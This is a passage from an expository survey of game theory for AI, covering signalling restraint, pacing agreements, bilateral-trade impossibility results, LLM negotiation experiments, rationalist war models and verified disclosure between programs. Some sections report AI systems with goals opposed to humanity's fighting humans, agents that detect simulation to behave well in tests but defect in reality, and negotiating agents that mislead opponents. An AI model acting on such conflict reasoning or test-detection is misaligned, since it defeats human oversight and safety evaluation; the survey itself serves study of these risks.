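Patell and Guest call the difficulty of finding such a penalty the power shift problem. A damaged reputation may matter little to a state that no longer needs other states' cooperation. Losing money held by a third party could become trivial if AI made the state far richer. One of their proposals is for the United States to keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a state with decisive power might take the chips back by force, and a stake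 large enough to restrain it might be too large for any government to accept.

They also describe a type shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that a player's type never changes, but governments change leaders, and leaders may change their aims once they have overwhelming power. Suppose a signal proves that a state is restrained today, but each year there is a 10% chance that the state turns aggressive. The chance that it is still restrained after five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A larger sacrifice today would not raise this figure. Penalties that still apply after the change could help, as could regular contact that gives other states fresh evidence.

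A state could avoid both problems by making aggression impossible, for example with AI systems that reliably refuse to take part in it. Developers don't yet know how to build such systems. Other states would also have to verify that no secret systems existed and that later versions had the same limits.

A weak signal of restraint may still be enough to prevent a war when other states are uncertain about capabilities as well as intentions. Suppose an adversary would lose 100 if the United States used decisive power against it and 30 in a preventive war. It attacks if it thinks the probability of the larger loss is above 30%. If it believes that the United States has a 50% chance of gaining such power and a 70% chance of then using it, that probability is 35%, so it attacks. A signal that lowers the 70% to 50% brings the probability down to 25% and prevents the war, even though the adversary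 is still far from reassured. But some signals could have the opposite effect. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

### The lag before capability becomes visible

Evidence about intentions comes too late if a developer can build up a large lead in private. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how long this evidence can be delayed before cooperation fails. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop and can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster can happen only when either firm's deployed system is ahead of safety research. The firms are "pacing" if their deployed systems stay level with safety research.

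Each firm's new capability stays hidden for a lag of L, until the firm deploys it. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival notices only when the first resulting model comes out, and the rival's response takes another L to reach the market. A longer lag therefore gives a cheating firm a larger lead.

Suppose that profits respond to progress as in the previous model, the discount rate is 0.3 and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the hazard is constant whenever deployed systems are ahead of safety, the formulas of Fudenberg and Koh give these limits:

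| Annual hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

When the hazard is below 0.125, racing is worth more to a firm than pacing, so monitoring can't help. At 0.25 or above, racing ahead is so dangerous that pacing can last without prompt monitoring. In between, pacing can last only if monitoring is prompt enough, and the longest workable lag is very sensitive to the hazard. A developer that couldn't tell a hazard of 0.13 from one of 0.15 wouldn't know whether it needed monitoring results within three months or within fourteen. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee cooperation, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

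The model assumes that a system creates no risk and earns nothing until it is deployed. If a developer's internal systems can cause harm or speed up its research, these figures understate the danger of a hidden lead.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace the frontier, and the heads of several other AI companies supported him. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can see its systems before deployment, so they could reduce the lag to the time between their reports. This would help only if the reports reached the company's rivals. A report that confirmed only that a developer was keeping to an agreed pace would be enough, and would reveal less than the developer's test results.

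In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, because each firm knows that the other is rational. The danger in *Racing to Ruin* is that firms that doubt their rivals' rationality will wait for proof that those rivals have stopped. Monthly reports would be fast enough to avoid most of that danger, but reports that took a year or more to reach rivals might not be. Regular reports would also help when a developer's type changes, since a promise made in 2026 is weak evidence of what the developer will do once it is far ahead. The commitments are voluntary, so a developer could end them when it had most to hide. But ending them would give its rivals a reason to suspect a change of plan before any new model came out.

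## Bargaining with private valuations: the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The rival firms in *Racing to Ruin* could fail to stop because each doubted that the other was rational. Two agents can also fail to make a deal that would benefit both, even if each knows the other is rational. Each has a reason to overstate how good a price it needs, and if both overstate too much, they won't reach a deal.

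Suppose one AI agent has a block of computing time to sell and another wants to buy it. The seller's type c is the lowest price it would accept, and the buyer's type v is the highest price it would pay. If v is higher than c, trade creates a gain of v − c. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every such trade unless it loses money or makes some traders take part against their interest.

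### What the theorem rules out

The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that each has a positive probability density throughout its own interval. The intervals overlap, so trade is sometimes beneficial and sometimes not. Each trader knows its own value and the distribution of the other's, and cares only about its average gain. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

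- **Efficiency:** ex post, the object goes to whoever values it more, whatever the two values turn out to be.
- **Incentive compatibility:** each trader does best by reporting its value truthfully if the other does.
- **Voluntary participation:** a trader that knows its own value, but not the other's, never expects to lose by taking part.
- **No subsidy:** the seller receives no more than the buyer pays.

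Real bargainers rarely report their values to anyone, but the revelation principle extends the theorem to them. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both traders for their values, work out what traders with those values would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. The theorem therefore applies to haggling, sealed bids and every other bargaining procedure.

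### The proof

Let F(t) be the probability that the seller's value is below t, and G(t) the probability that the buyer's is.

In an efficient mechanism, a buyer with value t gets the object with probability F(t). A buyer with a slightly higher value, t + ε, could pretend that its value was t. It would then get the object as often as a buyer with value t and pay the same, but the object is worth ε more to it. To keep this buyer from lying, the mechanism must leave it at least ε · F(t) better off than the buyer with value t. The difference can be at most ε · F(t + ε), or the buyer with value t would gain by claiming the higher value. These limits converge as ε shrinks, so a buyer's expected gain rises at the rate F(t) as its value rises. Economists call the gain a trader earns this way an information rent.

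Sellers earn a rent for the same reason. A seller with value t sells with probability 1 − G(t), and a seller with a slightly lower value could act as if its value were t. A seller's expected gain therefore rises at the rate 1 − G(t) as its value falls.

Averaging over all types gives the total rent. Every buyer with a value above t receives the gain F(t) at t, and a buyer has such a value with probability 1 − G(t). The buyer's average rent is therefore the integral of F(t)(1 − G(t)) over the buyer's interval. The seller's average rent is the integral of the same product over the seller's interval.

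The gains available to pay these rents also depend on this product. When trade is beneficial, v − c is the length of the stretch between the two values, and a given point t lies in that stretch with probability F(t)(1 − G(t)). The expected gain from efficient trade is therefore the integral of the product over all t. Together, the two traders' intervals cover every point where the product is positive, and they count the overlap twice. The rents therefore exceed the gains by

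∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt, taken over the overlap

which is always positive. Voluntary participation requires that even the lowest-value buyer and the highest-value seller expect at least zero, so the traders must receive at least their full rents. An outsider has to pay the difference.

### The uniform case

If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the product is t(1 − t), which integrates to 1/6. Efficient trade yields an expected gain of 1/6, but the buyer and the seller each receive a rent of 1/6, so the subsidy is also 1/6.

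A broker could provide the subsidy by charging the buyer the value the seller reports and paying the seller the value the buyer reports. If c = 0.3 and v = 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.7 and the broker loses 0.4. Neither trader can improve its own price by lying, so both report their values honestly.

Without a broker, the best mechanism has to give up some trades. A trade between a buyer with value v and a seller with value c yields a gain of d = v − c. It also adds 1 − v to the buyer's average rent, because buyers with higher values could claim to have value v, and c to the seller's, for a total of 1 − d. The gains can cover the rents only if d averages at least 1/2 across all trades. The mechanism should therefore allow the trades with the largest d, adding smaller ones until the average falls to 1/2. If trade happens whenever d ≥ k, the average is (1 + 2k)/3, which equals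 1/2 at k = 1/4. Full efficiency would require k = 0, where the average is only 1/3.

The difference d has density 1 − d for positive values, so the highest achievable expected gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 1/4 to 1, = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64

This is about 84% of the full 1/6. The mechanism misses 44% of the beneficial trades, but they are the least valuable ones.

A simple auction that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in a 1983 paper achieves this maximum. The buyer and the seller each submit a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when v − c is at least 1/4.

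We can check the buyer's strategy against the seller's asking prices, which are uniform between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid x by a small amount ε, it wins extra trades with probability 3ε/2, each worth v − x. It also pays ε/2 more on the trades it would have made anyway, which have probability (3/2)(x − 1/4). The gain and the loss balance when v − x = (x − 1/4)/2, which gives x = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same calculation for the seller gives the seller's strategy.

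### Why better reasoning does not remove the loss

Suppose v = 0.7 and c = 0.5. The buyer bids 0.55 and the seller asks for 0.58, so they lose a trade worth 0.2, even though each chose the price that was best on average given what it knew.

If both had named their true values, they would have traded at 0.6. But honesty is not an equilibrium, because against a seller that always asked for exactly its value, the buyer's best bid would be 2v/3, or 0.47, which would earn it a third more on average than bidding 0.7. Two agents that always told the truth would achieve the full gain of 1/6, but they would lose some of it if both became better at pursuing their own interests.

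An agent that is better at predicting the other's value does reduce the private information itself, but this may shrink the possible gains from trade without shrinking the proportion lost. If both traders' values were known to be uniform within the same range of width 0.1, the best mechanism would still miss 16% of the gains, although those gains would be a tenth as large.

### Ways around the theorem

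If the seller's value is always below 0.5 and the buyer's is always above it, trade is certain to produce gains, and a fixed price of 0.5 satisfies all four conditions. The two ranges of values do not overlap, so the gains from trade are enough to cover the traders' rents.

Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both agree is then fully efficient. But full efficiency becomes impossible if even a small positive density is added across the intervals from 1 to 4 for the seller and 0 to 3 for the buyer. Modelling an AI agent with a short list of types may therefore make an inefficient bargain look efficient.

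**Shared ownership.** Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that two partners who each own half of an asset can reallocate it efficiently. Suppose their values for the whole asset are uniform between 0 and 1. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at half the average bid. In equilibrium, a partner with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/6, so the partner with the higher value always wins. A partner does not know whether it will buy or sell, so the buyer's reason to bid low and the seller's reason to bid high partly cancel out. Even the partner that benefits least, with a value of 1/2, expects to gain 1/24.

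**Correlated values.** If a trader's own value is evidence about the other's, a mechanism can use side bets to discourage lying. Suppose a high-value seller thinks the buyer has a high value with probability 0.8, and a low-value seller thinks this probability is 0.2. A seller that claims a high value must accept a bet that pays it 1 if the buyer reports a high value and costs it 4 otherwise. An honest seller breaks even on average, while a low-value seller that lies expects to lose 3. An outsider can take the other side of the bet without losing money on average. But if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, an expected penalty of 1 would require stakes of about 25 on each side. The designer must also know the correlation, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of agent.

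In a large market, a trader has little to gain by lying because one trader's report rarely changes the price. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results showing that the inefficiency disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

An outside party such as a marketplace could subsidise trade, but one seeking a profit would increase the loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in the uniform case, a broker who controls all trade earns the most by allowing it only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The expected total gain then falls to 1/12, and the broker takes half of it.

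**Compulsory participation.** Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed an efficient mechanism that needs no subsidy but may make some traders worse off. If the traders split the cost of replacing the subsidy equally in the uniform case, a buyer with value v expects v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative for values below 0.41, so those buyers would leave if they could. A company could still use this mechanism if it made its agents commit to it before they learned their values, since each expects a gain of 1/12 at that point.

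Traders could also try to prove their values to each other, which would remove the private information instead of working around it.

### How language models bargain

Language models already bargain for people. In Project Deal, an experiment Anthropic ran in December 2025, Claude agents traded for about 70 people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total. Controlled experiments can also count the beneficial deals that agents miss.

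*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a setting where the theorem applies. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, making 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, and the two then exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Trade was beneficial for 400 of the listings and harmful to at least one side for the other 200.

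When trade was beneficial, OpenAI's o3 closed 98.0% of its deals as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 86.4%. The theorem sets the same limit for both models, so it cannot explain this difference. It probably explains little of the lost value either. For the listings taken from Craigslist, the seller's value was between 60% and 90% of the item's lowest reference price, and the buyer's was between 40% and 210%. A fixed price at 90% of that reference price would capture about 98% of the available gains but close only 89% of the beneficial deals, so a model's deal rate does not show how much value it lost. A high deal rate doesn't contradict the theorem, because agents that concede more than they should can close more deals than rational ones.

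Differences in the agents' strength affected who got the gains more than whether they reached a deal. On average, o3 took 77.0% of the surplus (the gain from trade) as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24.3% as a buyer, and only 11.6% when o3 was the seller. Bergemann and colleagues link o3's success to opening with an extreme price and then conceding enough to close the deal. Weaker sellers also accepted deals that lost them money. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 in 11.5% of cases where no beneficial trade existed. These are older models, but the same risk would arise wherever one side has a much stronger agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that o3 was the strongest negotiator and that the seller model affected the outcome more than the buyer model.

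Bergemann and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on examples of negotiation. As a seller against GPT-4.1, it then held out for better terms, and its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Counting failed deals as zero, its average share of the surplus was 38% before training and at most about 34% afterwards, since trained sellers kept at most 68% of the surplus in completed deals in any price range. A rational seller also gives up some deals to get a better price, but this one gave up so many that it earned less on average.

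*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) used the Chatterjee–Samuelson rules over several rounds, but always drew the buyer's value from a range above the seller's. Any failure to trade was therefore avoidable, and the theorem could not explain it. The five models closed between 97.5% and 100% of deals. When only one side knew both values, the other side got more of the surplus, which is the reverse of the usual prediction. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of it as an uninformed buyer. Another model judged the conversations and found that the informed agents often misled their opponents, but these agents then conceded towards the uninformed side's extreme offers. When the researchers trained a single model to maximise profit in both roles, it closed fewer deals against itself and lost up to 14% of the surplus.

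Delay can also waste gains from trade, even if the agents eventually agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied negotiations over a quantity and a payment, in which the buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low and the seller did not. Both kinds of buyer could trade profitably. In perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the agents always agree, after 1.25 rounds on average. In the main comparison of nine models, each playing against itself, the agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds. After applying the cost of delay stated in the prompts, they kept only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. This shortfall comes from how the agents played, but its size depends on the assumed cost of delay, and a round between language models takes only seconds.

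In Liang and Xu's experiments, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the surplus before delay costs, and the weakest group achieved 91.0%. The weakest group accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. But more capable models did not always get a larger share. Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest, kept only 27% as a seller against leading models from other companies. A firm can prevent loss-making deals by automatically checking the profit before its agent signs, but this would not recover the deals its agent fails to close.

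Erdogan and colleagues removed all private information in some tests. Three buyers and three sellers, all run by the same model, each submitted one price in a single round. When the agents knew their own values and how the others ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When they knew everyone's exact values, these figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. The theorem no longer applied, and the agents could have realised every gain by all naming the same suitable price. But many prices would have worked, and the agents had no way to agree on one. Knowing how much the others could concede, they demanded more, and buyers' bids fell below sellers' asking prices even where both could have profited.

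## Conflict from private information, and what verified disclosure can prevent

If two sides in a dispute fail to agree, they may fight and destroy part of what they both want, whereas a buyer and a seller who fail to agree each keep what they had. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational leaders would ever fight. Whatever a war decides, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and avoid the destruction.

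### Why rational opponents fight

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1 and each has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting costs each side 0.1, so a fight is worth 0.4 to each. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives the first side between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize to fighting. In general, this bargaining range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, where p is the first side's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of fighting. Such a settlement always exists if fighting is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

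Now suppose the first side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing what a fight would cost its opponent. A strong opponent would lose 0.1, so a fight is worth 0.4 to it. A weak one would lose 0.4, so a fight is worth only 0.1. Both types accept a demand for 0.6, but only the weak type accepts a demand for 0.9. If the opponent is weak with probability q, the larger demand yields

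0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q

The proposer's expected payoff from the larger demand is at least 0.6 when q is at least 0.4. At q = 0.8, this payoff is 0.8, so the proposer makes the larger demand and fights every strong opponent it meets. Each fight wastes 0.2, although neither side has made a mistake.

Fearon's own model allows a continuous range of costs. If the other side's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the proposer's best demand is 0.7, which leads to war 40% of the time. If the proposer's own cost of fighting rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its best demand falls to 0.6 and the risk of war falls to 20%.

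The proposer could ask its opponent how much it would lose in a fight, but a weak opponent would give the same answer as a strong one. Fearon proves that cheap talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the proposer doesn't choose its demand at random. Cheap talk could help in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race because some governments mainly wanted to match their opponent, but here every opponent wants the smallest possible demand. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but it can start the war it was meant to prevent.

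### Disputes that involve AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to future AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's. He argues that the two sides would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there is no record of earlier wars of this kind, and developers can't read a system's plans from its trained network.

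If an AI system put its chance of winning at 70% and humans put theirs at 60%, and conflict had costs of 0.1 for each side, the system would want at least 0.6 of the prize and humans at least 0.5, so no division could satisfy both. But a capability that is hard to measure doesn't by itself produce such a disagreement. Fearon, following Harsanyi, holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, however uncertain it is. Goldstein acknowledges this and adds three reasons for disagreement: AI systems and humans may analyse evidence differently, humans may be overconfident, and both sides may bluff. Disclosure could counter bluffing but would do less about the other two, because the sides could still draw different conclusions from the same facts.

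Fearon's other main cause of war is that one side cannot commit to keeping an agreement. Goldstein expects this problem to be severe if AI systems keep gaining power. Suppose the two sides divide a prize of 1 in each of two rounds, and a war in the first round decides who gets both prizes. Humans would win a war in the first round with probability 0.7 but a war in the second with probability only 0.2, and a war lowers each side's payoff by 0.2. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 to humans. Peace is worth less, at most 1 in total, because fighting in the second round would be worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to them, so the AI system could demand that round's whole prize.

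Humans therefore attack, even though both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 0.7 in each round. The AI system would have no reason to keep that deal once it was stronger. Neither side is hiding anything, so disclosure can't prevent this war. One of Goldstein's proposals is to cap increases in AI capabilities. In this example, peace becomes possible if humans' chance of winning never falls below 0.4.

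Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) suggest in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might avoid Fearon's problems by inspecting copies of each other, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three reasons why they might fight anyway. Redesigning itself to be transparent could take an AGI so long that its rival gained a decisive lead. AGIs might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design a successor. And the only way to find out how willing a very complex system is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

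Two AGIs could still come into conflict even if they knew each other's types completely. If each commits to accepting no less than 0.6 of a prize before learning of the other's commitment, they will fight. Clifton suggests that they could agree in advance on a second bargaining procedure to use if their first commitments are incompatible. He also warns that partly improving the ability to make commitments could increase the losses from conflict, because it also makes threats more credible.

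Spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent sees conflict as less of a loss. If the proposer in the first example counts half of its opponent's payoff as a loss to itself, it makes the risky demand when the probability that the opponent is weak is at least 0.31, instead of 0.4. Clifton points out that training could favour spite if it selects the agents that score highest relative to the others, since an agent can improve its rank by harming its rivals.

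### When silence gives the weak away

A strong opponent that could prove its strength would seem to have good reason to do so. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that the ability to prove a fact can be enough to make parties reveal all their private information, a result known as unravelling.

Suppose two sides settle a dispute by dividing the prize according to their chances of winning, and the opponent is equally likely to be any of five types, whose chances are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If no type discloses its chance, the opponent gets the average, 30% of the prize. The 40% and 50% types can get more by proving their strength. Once they do, a silent opponent must be one of the other three types, whose average is 20%, so the 30% type discloses too. The remaining two types average 15%, so the 20% type also discloses. Only the 10% type gains nothing by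 disclosing, and the other side can identify it because every other type has disclosed.

Unravelling stops early if some opponents can't prove their strength. Suppose this is true of half the opponents of each type. A silent opponent might then be strong, and the average for silent opponents settles at about 26%. The 10% and 20% types therefore do better by staying silent, even when they could prove their strength. An AI system whose developer has no accepted way to test it would be like an opponent without proof, and its silence would make it harder to tell that other silent systems are weak.

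An opponent also needs a reason to disclose its type. In the game with a single demand, a strong opponent that proves its type faces a demand for 0.6 and gets 0.4, the same as it would get from fighting, so it would stay silent if disclosing reduced its payoff even slightly. It gains from disclosing only if it expects a share of what the two sides save by not fighting, such as an equal split of the prize.

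The other side may also be able to exploit the information. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Convincing Russia of this might have won concessions, but as Fearon points out, Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements. Explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chance of success.

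### Disclosure on condition

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes an opponent with a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to verify the opponent's strength would also learn where its weak point is.

Suppose the proposer gains 0.1 and the opponent loses 0.2 if the proposer attacks the right place, while the proposer loses 0.2 if it attacks the wrong one. A proposer that has to guess loses 0.05 on average, so it attacks only once inspectors have found the weak point. A strong opponent that allowed inspection and received half the prize would get 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, less than the 0.4 it gets from fighting, so strong opponents don't disclose. If q is 0.8, the proposer still demands 0.9 and fights one opponent in five, just as it would if disclosure were impossible.

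DiGiovanni and Clifton address this by letting each player disclose its information only to a counterpart that has committed to using it in an agreed way. After learning its type, each player submits a commitment device with two parts. One part determines who the player discloses its type to, and the other determines what the player does. Both can depend on the other players' devices.

In the example, the two devices could commit the players to split equally if the opponent is strong, to give the proposer 0.9 if the opponent is weak, and never to attack the weak point. A strong opponent then gets 0.5 instead of 0.4, and a weak one still gets 0.1. The proposer's expected payoff rises from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the proposer submits any other device, the opponent discloses nothing and rejects every demand.

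This settlement would fail if players could only report their types. A weak opponent would claim to be strong and receive 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the arrangement isn't incentive compatible. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, which allows conditional commitments without verified disclosure, covers only incentive-compatible outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that condition because nobody can prove a false type. For the same reason, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to their setting.

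Their main result is a folk theorem, meaning a description of every payoff that some equilibrium can produce. With these devices, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each type at least what it could secure while being punished. The punishing players may share their information with each other, but not with the player they are punishing. Every efficient outcome that gives each type at least this minimum is therefore an equilibrium outcome.

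Many inefficient outcomes are also equilibria. In the example, fighting every time is one, because neither side can do better by changing its own strategy while the other always fights. The theorem shows that peace is possible, but not that the players will reach it or which of many peaceful divisions they will choose. The trading agents of Erdogan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they knew everyone's values but had to settle on one of many workable prices.

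### Programs that inspect one another

The devices in the theorem recognise only each other. A 2004 construction by Moshe Tennenholtz for the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same limitation. In it, a program reads its counterpart's source code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two programs written slightly differently therefore defect against each other, even if they would behave in exactly the same way.

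Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 alternative is a program that responds to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the nested simulations cooperates outright. Each earlier simulation then copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

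DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this to private information. Their program first checks whether its counterpart would disclose its type, and then whether it would carry out its part of the settlement. If the counterpart would do both, the program does the same. Otherwise, it usually punishes. All copies use a shared random signal, so they cooperate unconditionally at the same levels of simulation. The signal doesn't show a program how deep in the chain it is, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

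Cooperating outright now and then makes the program slightly exploitable. A deviating player can gain at most

u · (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

where u is the highest payoff in the game. For u = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02. But the chain is only sure to end when outright cooperation occurs at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average. The number of simulations can also grow exponentially with depth unless the programs reuse earlier results. At ε = 0.1, the average falls to 110 levels, but the possible gain from deviating rises to 0.23.

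### Whether an AI system could supply the proof

DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard and say that no existing AI system or human institution meets it. To meet it, an AI system would have to prove facts about its type, including its goals, and show that the system the other side inspected is the one that will act.

The source code of a language model reveals little about its goals, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably. Even a proof that a developer was running a particular network would leave much about its behaviour uncertain. In the simulated AI race of Pham and colleagues, the same model played very differently when its prompt changed. The developer would also have to disclose the prompt and prove that it wouldn't change the prompt after the inspection.

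Imperfect proof can still be useful if it fails rarely enough. Suppose some weak opponents could forge proof of strength. With q = 0.8, if more than one in six of them could do this, the proposer would again prefer to demand 0.9 instead of 0.6 from an opponent with proof.

A strong opponent must also consider whether the proposer will keep its promise. The opponent gains 0.1 by disclosing its type and settling. If the proposer might break its promise and attack the weak point, reducing the opponent's payoff by 0.2, disclosure is worthwhile as long as the chance of this is below 50%. If the weak point were so important that an attack would reduce the payoff by 2, the chance would have to be below 5%. Verification therefore needs to be more reliable when the disclosed information could be used to do more harm.

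DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure box to keep secrets safe during an inspection. The copies read each other's full code, report only what the commitment devices allow, and cannot otherwise act outside the box. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that this needs no mediator. But both sides must trust whoever built the box, and a copy's promise means little if its owner can run a different system outside.

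Hiding the depth of simulation from an AI agent is also harder than hiding it from a short program with a fixed set of inputs. An agent that browses the web or moves money receives many clues about whether its situation is real, which is also a problem for safety tests.

Clifton notes that unravelling would work again if the opponent could prove its strength without exposing its weak point. An outside inspector could make this possible by reporting only "strong" or "weak". The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host in September 2026 might eventually do this, though the two sides would then depend on a trusted third party, which the devices were meant to make unnecessary. Some kinds of strength would also be easier to confirm than others. Tests can establish that a system is capable, because it can't easily fake success on a difficult task. But the strong opponent in Fearon's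 game was strong because it would lose little by fighting, and for an AI system that depends partly on its values, which are harder to test.

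## Mechanisms that work without a known distribution of types

When agents can't prove their types, a designer must rely on their reports, and the best rules usually depend on how likely each type is. In the uniform example of Myerson and Satterthwaite, the best mechanism refuses every trade worth less than 1/4. That cut-off would be wrong for most other distributions. In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson objected that game theory assumed too much common knowledge of this kind. Traders may know the rules of an auction, but they rarely know one another's probability estimates. Wilson expected progress to come from theories that need fewer such assumptions, and economists now call this demand the Wilson doctrine.

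### Betting on what agents believe

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows how much surplus a seller can extract with a known prior. Suppose a seller auctions computing time to two AI agents. Each values it at 1 or 4, with equal probability, and the two values match 80% of the time. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. An agent with value 1 gains nothing. An agent with value 4 gains 3 if its rival has value 1, so its expected gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

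The seller can use a side bet to recover the 0.6 that an agent with value 4 expects to gain from the auction. Each agent pays 0.8 if its rival bids 4 and receives 0.2 if its rival bids 1. An agent with value 1 breaks even on this bet, because it expects to pay 0.2 × 0.8 and receive 0.8 × 0.2. An agent with value 4 expects to lose 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. An agent's own bid doesn't affect the side bet, so it still has no reason to lie. The seller earns as much as if it had known both values.

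Suppose the values really match only 75% of the time, and the agents know this. An agent with value 1 would lose 0.05 on average by taking part, so it stays away. The seller therefore sells nothing in the 37.5% of cases where both values are 1.

Weaker correlation requires higher stakes, as with the side bets in bilateral trade. If values match 51% of the time, each agent must risk about 37 on an item worth at most 4. If they actually match only 50% of the time, an agent with value 1 loses about 0.74 on average. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk.

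The bets also work only if an agent's beliefs reveal its value. Two agents with the same information about a rival would accept the same bets, even if one valued the item at 1 and the other at 4. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) considers families of priors that contain every mixture of their members. If beliefs fail to reveal values under even one prior in such a family, full extraction is impossible under almost every prior in it.

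### Outcomes that don't depend on beliefs

*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) separates an agent's payoff type, which covers its preferences and any information that affects payoffs, from its beliefs about the other agents. The designer chooses an outcome for each combination of payoff types and asks whether she can achieve those outcomes whatever the agents believe about each other.

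A designer can get truthful reports without knowing the distribution of types if the mechanism is ex post incentive compatible, which means that each agent does best by telling the truth when the others do, whatever their types are. Telling the truth is then also best on average, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the others' types.

The converse holds if the designer wants exactly one outcome for each combination of payoff types. A rule that works under all beliefs must work for an agent that is certain of its rivals' types, whichever types those are. This requirement is ex post incentive compatibility. Bergemann and Morris show that the two conditions are also equivalent when agents value money the same way at every level of wealth and the designer can set payments without restriction.

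The equivalence can fail if the designer accepts several outcomes, such as any set of payments that adds up to zero. She can then let the agents' beliefs determine which acceptable outcome occurs, so she may have a workable rule for each set of beliefs even if no single rule works for all of them. In an earlier version of the paper, Morris and Bergemann (2004) explain that a designer who can set payments freely can learn the agents' beliefs completely. She then only has to distinguish between agents that have the same beliefs but different payoffs.

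### One auction under three standards

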